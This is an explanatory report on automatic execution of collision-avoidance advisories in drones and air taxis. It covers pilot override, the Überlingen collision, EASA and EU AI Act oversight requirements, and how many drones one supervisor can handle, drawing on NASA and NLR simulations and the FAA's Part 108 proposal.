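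Pilots can also miss a spoken notice. *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, by Bleakley and Sunil, describes a simulation in the Netherlands in which an experienced remote pilot was already turning away from an airliner when TCAS issued the instruction "monitor vertical speed". He didn't notice that this was a resolution advisory (RA), partly because the phrase resembled the milder alert "traffic, monitor", and he kept turning. The controller had expected a vertical maneuver and was surprised when the drone ended up three miles off course.

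Automatic execution might not have prevented this. TCAS controls only climbs and descents, so an automated aircraft could follow the RA vertically while its pilot continued the turn. Bleakley and Sunil recommend that a pilot stop any earlier avoidance maneuver as soon as an RA appears.

### What the pilots preferred

Sadler, Rorie and colleagues (2020) report in *Display and Automation Considerations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* that all five drone pilots called the automation useful despite its failures. Three were comfortable with automatic avoidance and two were not, while four were comfortable with the automatic return. The pilots ranked full automation with the one-word spoken notice first, automatic avoidance alone second, and the same fully automated design without the notice last.

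In the air taxi, 7 of 12 pilots preferred automatic RAs to manual ones. They rated the automatic avoidance 4.0 out of 5 for effectiveness and the automatic return 3.6, and considered the return somewhat riskier. Smith and colleagues point out that the automatic avoidance never failed in their study, which helps explain its high score.

Both groups viewed automation more favorably than the drone pilots in the later ACAS Xu simulation, who had flown every RA by hand and mostly objected to full automation. Experience with the automation may have made the first two groups more willing to accept it, but all the groups are too small and too different to be sure.

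Workload in the air taxi was low with or without automation, and the small difference between the scores means little. Sadler (2019), in *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis*, planned to measure workload and overrides in the drone experiment too, but the results presentation contains no figures for either. The pilots in both studies had no other tasks, so automation had little workload to reduce.

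### Getting back on course

The air taxi pilots disengaged the automatic return in 14 of 120 encounters, nearly twice as often as they disengaged the avoidance maneuver. The return logic waited for the clear-of-conflict message, then for all warning bands to disappear, then for another five seconds before handing the aircraft to the autopilot. The autopilot sometimes tried to reach the old route by continuing the turn through a full circle, which in some encounters would have put the aircraft back on a collision course with the same intruder.

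Pilots were not reliably better than the automation at judging when to return to course. All four severe losses of well clear in the study, including those in manual flight, happened because a pilot tried to return too early.

Drone pilots complained instead that they couldn't predict when the return would start. They took 4 to 8 seconds to notice the end of an RA and call the controller, and by then the aircraft was already turning back. Rorie and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could wait for the pilot's approval before returning. That would lose most of the time saved by automating the return, but speed usually matters less once the conflict is over.

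A pilot cannot approve a maneuver when the link to the drone is lost. NLR and General Atomics, the drone manufacturer that funded the work, simulated this case near Rotterdam airport with a SkyGuardian, a drone with a 24-meter wingspan. Three retired controllers, each with at least 30 years' experience, handled the traffic, and an active military MQ-9 pilot flew the drone. Because the SkyGuardian climbs slowly, the researchers reduced the vertical speed for a first resolution advisory from 1,500 to 500 feet per minute.

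The link failed after takeoff. The drone changed its transponder code to 7400, which signals a lost link, and flew at 3,000 feet toward a planned holding point. About 20 seconds after the failure, the remote pilot telephoned the approach controller to confirm the procedure. On the way, the drone met a departing Boeing 737 whose pilot had instructions to ignore his own resolution advisory (RA). The drone automatically followed its TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft passed safely. The drone then climbed back to 3,000 feet and continued to the holding point.

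The remote pilot did not know about the resolution advisory (RA) at the time because no traffic data reached the ground. The controller could follow it because the simulator displayed RAs on his screen, although Dutch controllers' real equipment did not. The pilot would have liked the controller to tell him about the RA by telephone, in case the link came back during the maneuver.

Afterward the participants discussed whether the drone should have stayed at its new altitude instead. They preferred the return, for three reasons:

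- A controller can predict where the drone will go.
- A drone that stays low might leave controlled airspace.
- A drone that levels off between the standard altitudes can block more than one of them, and the controller has to clear other traffic from each.

The return could bring back the original conflict, but Bleakley and Sunil expect TCAS and the controller to resolve it again. They recommend this behavior even for a drone that was climbing or descending to its approved altitude when the RA came.

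The reasoning is sound for controlled airspace, where a controller can move the other aircraft out of the way, but weaker elsewhere. The simulated drone relied only on TCAS, so it had no protection against aircraft without transponders. Nobody could have stopped a badly timed return like the ones the air taxi pilots interrupted. The recommendation is also based on one lost-link scenario and a discussion afterward, not on a comparison of both behaviors in flight.

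### What would decide the AI level

These conventional systems have no AI level, but if a neural network chose the maneuvers, the level would depend on details that the experiments varied or left open. The ATM Master Plan, Europe's plan for modernizing air traffic management, already lists automating RAs as a step before ACAS Xu.

Level 2A would be easiest to justify for a system that announces its maneuver early, shows the traffic that led to it, and stops at the pilot's first contrary command. The air taxi pilots who interrupted descents near the ground were checking the system's decisions against what they could see, which supports 2A for a pilot on board. A remote pilot would need terrain on the display to make the same check.

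The 2019 drone design fits Level 2B better. It maneuvered at once, and pilots needed several seconds to notice that nothing was happening. They could stop any maneuver but had little time to judge it. The spoken "Executing" gave pilot and machine some of the shared awareness that 2B calls for, though they could not redistribute tasks as EASA describes.

A system would move to Level 3A if the pilot could intervene only in selected maneuvers, after an alert. Adding the failure alarm that the drone pilots asked for would not by itself move a system to that level, because a pilot with an alarm and a live traffic display can still override any maneuver. But a good alarm makes it tempting for a manufacturer to remove the display or give the pilot other work. If it did either, a "Disengage" button would no longer be enough to justify a Level 2 claim.

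### What the simulations can't show

Twelve pilots flew 120 encounters with automatic RAs and had no near mid-air collisions. If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Here that is 2.5 percent, or one near mid-air collision in 40 encounters. The uncertainty is larger than this because all the pilots flew the same ten encounters, so the trials weren't fully independent. The absence of near mid-air collisions in both the automatic and manual sets therefore can't show whether automatic RAs are safer than manual ones.

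Mid-air collisions are even rarer, with a ten-year average for jet transports below 0.1 per million flight hours, according to a chart by Katz and colleagues. The two NASA experiments together took about 45 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because scripted encounters involve far more danger per hour than ordinary flying. But the computer simulations that estimate collision risk would need a model of when pilots override the automation, and 8 overrides by a handful of helicopter pilots provide little data for one.

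Like the pilots in the TCAS II simulation, the air taxi pilots met a conflict every few minutes, and Smith and colleagues consider their response times the fastest one could reasonably expect. The pilots also had perfect sensor data and no wind. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes NASA's later flight tests of ACAS Xr with two crewed helicopters, completed in October 2023. Flight tests add real conditions, but they don't reproduce the months of uneventful work that might dull a pilot's attention. Records from airliners that fly RAs automatically would be better evidence of whether it does.

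Some failures are also harder for a pilot to notice than others. The 2019 automation failed by doing nothing, which a pilot can recognize because the heading doesn't change. A learned component might instead turn the aircraft promptly and smoothly in the wrong direction. The pilot would have to know the right direction to catch that error, and neither NASA experiment tested whether pilots would notice it.

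## What review and override require

In NASA's air taxi simulation, the pilots who stopped automatic descents near the ground could see the terrain, had a control stick in hand and had time to act. A remote pilot with a "Disengage" button may have neither the view nor the time. People call both oversight, a term that covers at least six powers, each of which requires different information, controls and time.

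### Six powers that people call oversight

| Power | What the person has to know | Control needed | Time needed | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a maneuver first | The proposed maneuver and the traffic that prompted it | Accept or reject | Seconds, taken from the maneuver itself | The aircraft doesn't maneuver |
| Veto it within a time window | The same, and how long the window stays open | Reject | The whole window, in every encounter | The aircraft maneuvers |
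| Stop it midway | What the aircraft is doing and whether it is working | Disengage | Enough to leave room for another maneuver | The maneuver continues |
| Replace it | All nearby traffic, the terrain, and the advisory the other aircraft is following | Steering commands | The most, since the person has to find a better maneuver | The maneuver continues |
| Disable the function in advance | The conditions of the coming flight and any known faults | On-off switch | Minutes or hours before an encounter | The function stays on |
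| Examine the record afterward | Sensor data, decisions and commands in order | None over that flight | Days or weeks | A fault may recur |

A drone that needs the pilot's approval does nothing if the pilot is distracted or the link is down. A drone that gives the pilot a window to veto its maneuver avoids the traffic anyway, but it has to wait for the window to close in every encounter, even when the pilot has no objection.

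Stopping is less useful in the air than on the ground. A factory robot that stops is usually safe, but an airplane has to keep flying. If the pilot halts an avoiding turn halfway, the drone continues on a heading nobody chose, possibly toward the intruder. The pilot or a conventional backup system then has to supply another maneuver.

Replacing a maneuver takes the most knowledge, because an escape from one aircraft can lead into another. Disabling the function requires no quick reaction. A pilot about to inspect a mast might switch off automatic descents for that part of the flight. But the pilot can't account for traffic that hasn't appeared yet, and has no protection if they forget to switch the function back on.

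Reviewing the record after a flight is too late to help that flight, but reviewing the records of a thousand flights can reveal a recurring fault that would look like bad luck on any one of them.

### What a late start costs

Suppose a resolution advisory (RA) comes 25 seconds before the closest approach and calls for a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Starting the climb five seconds late would leave the aircraft 125 feet lower at the closest approach. The vertical limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 100 feet. The delay could reduce a vertical separation of 200 feet to 75, which is an NMAC if the aircraft are also within 500 feet horizontally.

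The 25-second figure is an assumption. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the Überlingen collision, gives 35 seconds as the TCAS threshold above 20,000 feet. The threshold varies with altitude, and 25 seconds is plausible for an encounter at a lower altitude. The climb rate matches the FAA's account, in which the crew should reach 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds.

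An aircraft can't reach that rate instantly. If its vertical speed builds up evenly, the height it gains in feet is

h = 25 × (T − d − r/2)

Here T is the warning time, d is the delay before the aircraft starts to respond, and r is the time it needs to reach the full rate, all in seconds. Each second of delay still subtracts 25 feet, and a five-second build-up subtracts another 62.5 feet.

Real aircraft may take longer to build up vertical speed. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), the Boeing's crew at Überlingen switched off the autopilot about two seconds after their resolution advisory, and the aircraft needed 12 more seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute. With the same timing and 25 seconds of warning, an aircraft would move 425 feet vertically, compared with 563 feet for an immediate response and a five-second build-up.

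For a remote pilot, the delay includes the radio link time and the time the pilot takes to recognize the advisory and send a command. The table uses an illustrative link time of one second in each direction. The pilot times are averages from NASA's 2019 ground-station experiment.

| Response to a climb advisory | Total delay | Height gained with 25 s of warning | With 35 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution | 0 s | 563 ft | 813 ft |
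| Five-second response | 5 s | 438 ft | 688 ft |
| Remote pilot: 6.1 s, plus link | 8.1 s | 360 ft | 610 ft |
| Remote pilot after a silent failure of the automation: 14.9 s, plus link | 16.9 s | 140 ft | 390 ft |

TCAS already allows five seconds for the pilot to react, so the remote pilot in the third row is only about 78 feet short of the climb its timing allows for. TCAS can also strengthen an advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, and an aircraft that can climb that fast needs 7.5 seconds to make up 125 feet. The Shadow drone climbs at 500 feet per minute, so it loses only 42 feet in five seconds, but it could gain at most 208 feet in the full 25.

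A five-second veto window uses up 125 feet in every encounter, and over this link it leaves the pilot three seconds to decide. A veto window is better suited to the earlier remain-well-clear guidance.

### What EASA asks for

In the human factors chapter of Issue 02, EASA relies on existing rules for interface design at Level 1A. It adds objectives for explanations from Level 1B upward, and for teamwork, errors and failures at Level 2.

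An explanation has to be clear, valid and relevant, which means the user can judge from it whether a decision is appropriate. It might give the system's goal, the factors it weighed and the data it used. The company has to decide how much detail to include, and the explanation should be short in urgent situations.

EASA's advice on when to give users information is hard to apply to collision avoidance. It advises informing users about short-term, tactical actions beforehand, partly to avoid startling them. But it also sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical. An avoidance maneuver is both tactical and time-critical. A sensible compromise is to announce the maneuver before it starts and give the reasons afterward. Until then, the pilot has to rely on knowledge of the system gained in training, which EASA calls latent explainability.

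The objective most relevant to override concerns cross-checks. At Level 2A, EASA expects feedback early enough for the user to "double check or veto" any decision or action. The company has to consider how much information the user must absorb and how critical the action is, but EASA lets the company decide how many seconds to allow.

Another EASA objective is that the system should detect poor decisions by the user in time-critical situations, then alert and assist the user. A detect-and-avoid system could meet this objective by warning a pilot whose command contradicts a resolution advisory. EASA doesn't discuss the case in which the pilot has a good reason for the command.

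When the system fails, it should diagnose the failure, alert the user by sight or sound, propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms. The 2019 ground station, which displayed "Engaged" while the drone flew straight on, would not have met this standard. But the full sequence takes longer than most RAs allow. It is more useful before an encounter, when the system could warn the pilot that the drone has left its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions for which its learned component was designed and tested. EASA wants users to have procedures for such warnings, which would give a pilot grounds for disabling the function in advance. In its chapter on risk mitigation, EASA says a company may provide a switch for this "when relevant".

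EASA also expects people to accept wrong outputs more often as systems move from Level 1B to 2A to 2B. User review would therefore become less reliable as the system gains authority.

EASA covers recording in a separate objective outside the human-factors chapter. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and capture inputs, outputs and the user's interactions in the order they occur. An airborne system needs memory that survives a crash. EASA adds that investigators may also need voice recordings or images of what the user did at the workstation. For a drone, they would also need timestamps from both ends of the link to distinguish a command sent late from one delayed in transmission.

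### Article 14 of the AI Act

EASA wrote Issue 02 before the EU had adopted the AI Act, so its objectives don't follow the Act point by point. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
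- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities cover disabling, stopping and replacing. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output in advance, though it requires two people to confirm identifications by certain biometric systems. Article 12 covers records. The "safe state" is the difficult part for an aircraft because it depends on where the other aircraft is going.

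Article 14 does not apply directly to drones. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to systems covered by EU aviation law on unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment. One is Article 108, which obliges the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Human oversight of detect-and-avoid systems therefore becomes a legal duty only when such rules take effect, and no date has been set. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's own high-risk duties, which now start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that the Act regulates directly.

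### How an override can cause a collision

A pilot who maneuvers against a coordinated RA can steer into the path the other aircraft's system has selected. This happened over Überlingen on July 1, 2002, when a passenger Tupolev Tu-154 and a cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet.

One controller in Zurich was working at two screens ten feet apart. The telephone line and the visual conflict alert were out of service for maintenance, and an unexpected arrival at another airport was taking up his attention. The table combines the FAA and BFU timelines.

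| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | The Tupolev's pilot in command orders the descent |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's crew switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
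| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent while the controller is busy with the other arrival |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. If the Tupolev had climbed and the Boeing had descended, each at 1,500 feet per minute, the vertical distance between them would have grown by 50 feet every second. Both descended instead, so their maneuvers largely canceled out. TCAS can reverse an advisory, but in this encounter it strengthened both advisories.

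The Tupolev's crew did review the advisory. The copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and was told that the controller was guiding them down. But neither the crew nor the controller knew that the other aircraft had an instruction to descend, which was the one fact the crew needed. The controller also told them that the traffic was at their two o'clock, to the right, although it was approaching from the left.

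The crew's decision was consistent with their manual, which ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS. Investigators found that both crews had followed their own airline's procedures, and that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The FAA quotes the investigators' conclusion that an RA has the highest priority and that checking it with a controller could use up the time left to avoid a collision. A manufacturer that lets pilots override an automatic RA would have to settle the same question of priority beforehand.

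### What a pilot may know that the system doesn't

The sensors and logic behind an RA are not always right, which is a reason to let pilots override it. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a transponder, and the air taxi software had no terrain data. If an altitude sensor is wrong, the system may calculate a precise escape based on the wrong position.

Überlingen is itself an argument against strict compliance, because the Boeing's crew followed their RA and still collided with the Tupolev. In a statement published with the report, Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the collision, since they could hear the controller's conversation with the Tupolev. An attentive crew might have inferred that the other aircraft was descending too. But they would have had to do so within seconds and then guess whether the Tupolev would obey TCAS after all. If both crews had switched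 from descending to climbing, they could still have collided.

Whether a pilot has a good reason to override depends partly on the source of the pilot's information. A pilot who sees a hill or a glider that the system can't detect has a good reason. The Tupolev's crew relied on a controller's view of an aircraft that TCAS was already tracking and had coordinated with. That was a much weaker reason to reject the advisory, even before the controller gave the wrong direction.

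A display could help pilots make this distinction by showing which aircraft prompted the RA, whether the two systems have coordinated, and which sensors or terrain data are missing. It would be most useful if pilots saw what was missing before any conflict, because once an RA appears, they may have time only to act on what they already know.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft use a compromise that makes overrides rare. Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to protect pilots who are about to fly into the ground because they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious. The system compares the aircraft's position and path with a terrain map and warns the pilot when impact is imminent. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, flies away from the ground and returns control. The pilot can override it. Lockheed Martin credits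 the system with reducing the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, and began to integrate it into the F-35 in 2019.

The automatic pull-up system is designed to act late because fighter pilots often fly low and steeply, and an earlier pull-up would interrupt maneuvers they had chosen. By the time the system intervenes, an alert pilot would almost certainly have acted already, so the lack of a response is good evidence that the pilot needs help. An unconscious pilot, much like a remote pilot who has lost the link to the aircraft, can neither approve nor stop a maneuver.

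Automatic execution of resolution advisories (RAs) in drones also lets the pilot act first, but it can't wait as long as it could in a fighter, which can change its path far more quickly. A drone that takes five seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute needs 6.5 seconds to climb 100 feet, and the Shadow needs at least 12.

Terrain also doesn't move or carry its own avoidance system, and a map of it is available before takeoff. A fighter pilot who overrides the system risks hitting the ground, while a drone pilot who overrides an RA may undo a maneuver coordinated with another aircraft. The fighter example is therefore a good argument for automatic action when the pilot doesn't respond, but weak evidence about whether overriding an RA is safe.

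### When a learned policy takes over again

After an override, control usually returns to the automation. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens next when the automation is a learned policy with memory. The policy steers a drone through traffic to its destination, and the override may come from a pilot, a backup system or the detect-and-avoid system itself.

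Such a policy needs memory because its sensors show only part of the situation. At each step, a neural network updates an internal summary of what it has received and uses that summary to choose the next turn. During an override, the network continues to propose turns and update the summary, but the aircraft flies someone else's turns. When control returns, the summary reflects a flight the policy didn't steer. The policy may choose a poor turn as a result, which changes what the sensors show next and distorts the summary further.

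The simulated drone flew at 1.5 meters per second in a square 20 meters wide with ten other aircraft. It could sense at most three of them at a time, and it received its destination in only five of every 45 tenth-of-a-second steps. A policy without memory reached the destination in about 10 percent of runs, even when there were only three other aircraft.

Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice with the same starting conditions and random seed for the traffic. The policy flew one run alone, and in the other a supervisor took over for one or two seconds. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 1.5 seconds afterward, to avoid attributing the supervisor's mistakes to the policy. They also tested three designs whose inputs indicate when someone has overridden the policy and which turn it had proposed. Training included overrides for all the policies.

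| Result | Ordinary policy with memory | Policies that receive override information |
|---|---|---|
| Collided after the override, but not in the uninterrupted run | 15% | 4–6% |
| Failed after the override, but succeeded in the uninterrupted run | 23% | 7–14% |
| The same, when a human operator intervened | about 65% | 21–25% |

To separate the effect of memory from the effect of being off course, the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a drone that had flown the uninterrupted path. Collisions rose by 4.6 percent although the drone's position hadn't changed, so the altered memory caused some of the harm on its own. Clearing the memory after an override made matters worse, because this also erased the policy's information about the traffic and the drone's destination.

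These figures don't show that overrides do more harm than good. They include flights that an override caused to fail but not those it saved. A failure could also mean that the drone ran out of time. The simulation was two-dimensional and tiny, so a two-second override took up a large share of a flight. The human test had one operator and 40 interrupted flights for each design.

The problem also doesn't affect every avoidance system. Conrad and colleagues exclude short-range collision avoidance, where the software can calculate a new maneuver from the current traffic. ACAS X stores little beyond its previous advisory and its current tracks. The risk lies with the learned navigator that resumes the flight after the avoidance maneuver. A pilot who has just avoided one aircraft may not expect the navigator to steer worse than before.

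Long continuous overrides caused the most failures. A separate test compared pairs of runs, one interrupted and one uninterrupted. With four half-second overrides, the interrupted run failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded in about 30 percent of pairs. With a single two-second override, this happened in 48 percent. A pilot avoiding another aircraft can hardly return control every half second, so the manufacturer has to design and test the policy for longer interruptions.

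## One supervisor for many aircraft

A supervisor who acts only on alerts can oversee many more drones than a pilot who has to watch each one. At Level 3A, the supervisor may override selected decisions after an alert. In EASA's example, a fleet operator does this by ending one drone's flight.

Suppose one person supervises 20 delivery drones. One drone turns away from a light aircraft, then returns to its route. It raises no alert, and the supervisor may never learn of the encounter. An hour later, two position sensors on another drone give conflicting readings, and the supervisor gets an alert. While the supervisor reads it and orders that drone to land, nobody is watching the other 19.

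EASA doesn't list the decisions that a supervisor must be able to override. A company could therefore let the supervisor end a flight but not change an avoiding turn, and still argue that its system is Level 3A.

### Ending a flight and correcting a maneuver

The supervisor can end a flight with one command, knowing only that something is wrong with that drone. This works for a failing battery but does little in an encounter that has already begun. A drone descending from 400 feet at 500 feet per minute takes 48 seconds to reach the ground, whereas the whole encounter lasted 13 seconds in the head-on case with a short-range sensor. Cutting the motors would bring the drone down in five or six seconds, but it could hit someone on the ground. A descent may also take the drone into the path of an aircraft below it.

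Correcting a maneuver takes much more knowledge. The supervisor has to find the right drone, see the intruder, the obstacles and the neighboring drones, and then choose a better path. *FleetScape*, a 2026 paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, describes two difficulties. Many control stations spread the information over camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, and the operator has to convert a desired movement into a command that fits the direction the drone is facing. On a map with north at the top, for example, a drone flying south moves to the left when it turns right. *FleetScape* also cites research in which larger fleets raised operators' workload and reduced their situational awareness.

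Both powers depend on an alert, and the system can raise one only for a problem it detects. If a learned detector misses a glider, the drone flies on and the supervisor has no reason to intervene. A separate traffic service could warn of aircraft that broadcast their position, but the glider may not broadcast. Failing to detect an aircraft is among the most serious failures a DAA system can have, and the right to override after an alert does not protect against it.

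### How many drones one person can supervise

One person has supervised 100 robots at once, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering and operations, reports this result from field studies by Adams and colleagues (2023). The studies were part of OFFSET, a program of the US military research agency DARPA that considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. A drone about to meet another aircraft can't stop and wait for the supervisor to catch up, the way a ground robot usually can.

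In another DARPA program, CODE, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. *GURU* concludes that the human should set goals and limits, handle exceptions and give authorizations, while the aircraft do the time-critical work. This division of work is close to Level 3A and assigns collision avoidance to the aircraft.

People's own estimates of how many drones they can manage are much lower than 100. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators handled detection alerts from several drones, with and without software that recommended actions. They believed they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the software and 6.83 without it. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.039), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Even if the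 effect is real, it is less than one extra drone, and the estimates measure confidence rather than performance.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) tests how well people keep track of a group of drones by eye. Participants watch seven-second clips of drones in four colors flocking across a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone vanishes, and at the end the participant names its color and rates the mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers vary the number of drones and examine whether the size of the previous swarm affects the answers. Such an effect would matter for a supervisor whose fleet changes size during a shift. They note that software could often flag a real failure automatically, so the task measures the capacity to monitor a group, not the response to an alert.

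None of these tasks involved correcting an avoidance maneuver. The closest evidence on response times is still NASA's experiment with a single drone, in which pilots took an average of 14.9 seconds to send a command after the automation failed without an alarm. A fleet supervisor would probably take longer because they would first have to find the drone, although a clear alert would save some of that time. How often a fleet supervisor would miss a collision alert altogether is unknown, and small laboratory studies are a poor way to find out if such alerts are rare.

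### How often alerts overlap

Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate the largest fleet one person can control. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone can work between interventions divided by the time each intervention takes. For a drone that needs one minute of attention every two hours, the fan-out is 120. But a person controlling 120 such drones would have no free time, so they could never catch up after a delay.

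The overlap between alerts sets a lower limit. Suppose each of 20 drones raises one alert per two flight hours, which gives 10 alerts an hour, and each alert takes one minute to handle. If the alerts arrive independently, the chance that at least one more arrives during that minute is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the number of alerts per hour and t is the handling time in hours. With λ = 10 and t = 1/60, the chance is about 15 percent. The table extends the example to larger fleets and adds the average wait if the supervisor handles alerts in order of arrival.

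| Drones | Alerts per hour | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Chance of another alert within the minute | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 17% | 15% | 6 s |
| 50 | 25 | 42% | 34% | 21 s |
| 100 | 50 | 83% | 57% | 150 s |

The supervisor of 20 drones is idle for five minutes out of six, but some alerts still have to wait. The average wait of six seconds is misleading because most alerts don't wait at all. Those that do are delayed by 36 seconds on average, which is longer than the whole warning time of many resolution advisories.

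A supervisor could put a battery alert aside to deal with a collision alert, so software that ranks alerts by urgency should help. The advising software in the 2025 experiment did something similar, but its list took a few seconds to update, and operators handled many alerts that weren't on it. That delay hardly matters for most alerts, but a collision alert may leave the supervisor only 13 seconds. Ranking also doesn't help when two drones need urgent attention at once.

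### Why alerts cluster

The calculation assumes that each drone's problems are independent of the others'. Drones in a fleet share weather, airspace and equipment, so their alerts often have a common cause. A gust front can push several drones off their routes within a minute. A helicopter crossing a delivery area can meet one drone after another. If the drones use the same traffic data service and it fails, the whole fleet may raise alerts at the same time. A drone's avoidance turn can also bring it close to another drone, which then has to turn too.

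If alerts were independent and averaged 10 an hour, five or more would arrive in the same minute about once in two years of continuous operation. A storm affecting several aircraft at once could cause that on any summer afternoon. If each alert took one minute to handle, the supervisor would reach the fifth after four minutes. The hourly average might still be 10, so a company could report a light workload even if its supervisor was overwhelmed whenever alerts clustered.

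Grouping alerts would help in some of these cases. If a storm affects 12 drones, the supervisor could land them all with one command. But 12 drones avoiding the same helicopter may need 12 different maneuvers, and a single command to descend could send some of them toward it. A realistic test of a fleet-control station should include a failure that affects many aircraft at once, as well as a steady flow of separate alerts.

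### What the FAA proposes in Part 108

Under current US rules for small drones, as *GURU* notes, nobody may fly several at once without a waiver, and the same limit applies to commanding them and to watching them as an observer. FAA (2025) published its Part 108 proposal for flights beyond the operator's sight on August 7, 2025. It moves much of the work from individual pilots to companies and their automated systems. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions that certified operators would have to fill, neither of which requires a pilot certificate:

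- The operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including compliance with the rules and the training of staff.
- The flight coordinator directly oversees the aircraft and intervenes "to ensure safe conditions, if necessary".

A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the drone's make and model, according to *Part 108 Explained*, a guide by the training company Pilot Institute. Shifts could last up to 14 hours a day, within a limit of 50 hours a week. In the 20-drone example, there would be 140 alerts in a 14-hour day.

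The proposal sets no single limit on how many drones one coordinator may supervise. The manufacturer would state the ratio in the drone's manual, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. Permits for lower-risk operations limit a company's fleet to 100 drones for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveys and 10 for agriculture, but these limits are not per person. It makes some sense for the manufacturer to set the ratio because it knows how often its drones raise alerts, but it also has a commercial interest in a high number and may know little about the weather and traffic where its customers fly.

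It is less clear whether every flight would have a coordinator. The FAA lists the position as a requirement for certified operators, but a commercial guide by SkyTrade says a coordinator is needed only where the manufacturer's instructions call for one. Experts interviewed for Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* also thought the proposal's distinctions about oversight were inconsistent in places.

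The proposal places avoidance duties mainly on the drone and on data services. Drones would have to detect and avoid cooperating aircraft automatically and yield to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B. They would also have to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing, but only over the most densely populated areas. Approved companies could supply services that keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft, for example by comparing flight plans before takeoff. Pilots of crewed aircraft would get little help from their displays, because the proposal forbids drones to transmit ADS-B. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that pilot groups call this a "one-way visibility gap".

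During an avoidance maneuver, the coordinator could send high-level commands through the automated system but could not fly the drone directly. A command to land or return would presumably count as high-level, but a command to turn five degrees further right might not. The coordinator would then have little more power than the human in EASA's fleet example. Operators who now rely on skilled pilots objected that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop. *Part 108*, a set of suggested comments from Drone U, another training company, recommends keeping manual override for pilots or supervisors in degraded conditions.

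It is unknown whether the final rule answers these objections. The FAA reopened comments until February 11, 2026, but only on right-of-way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. More than half of the original comments concerned right-of-way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026). The final rule went to regulatory review in July, but its substance was not public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, suggested that little had changed, saying in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that what has been public is "very much what's coming".

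The FAA has little experience of drone flights beyond visual line of sight without people watching the sky. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that operators made more than 40,000 flights beyond visual line of sight in BEYOND, the FAA's test program, but fewer than 763 of them, or under 2 percent, without a visual observer. Even if none of those 763 had involved a serious conflict, the true rate of serious conflicts could still be about one in 250 flights. The US Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) calls on the FAA to plan better for how drones will communicate with other aircraft and avoid them.

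### European rules and proposals

In the EU, most flights beyond visual line of sight fall into the "specific" category, where operators need an authorization based on a risk assessment called SORA. The assessment considers how likely the drone is to meet crewed aircraft and how well the operator can avoid them in flight. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) amends the guidance for these rules.

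European rules of the air assume a pilot in command who can see the situation. In the *White Paper on a Strategy for Enabling ‘Specific’ Category BVLOS UAS Operations* (2025), five industry associations argue that this assumption suits remote flights poorly. They also find no clear way to get credit for a DAA system in the risk assessment, except where crewed aircraft are very unlikely to fly. They add that most DAA standards aren't designed for small drones and may require separation too large for commercial work. They want EASA to recognize suitable standards by 2027 and to propose lasting changes to the rules of the air by 2029. In the meantime, they favor reserving airspace for drones or requiring crewed aircraft in certain zones to be electronically visible, which would make encounters rarer and easier to detect.

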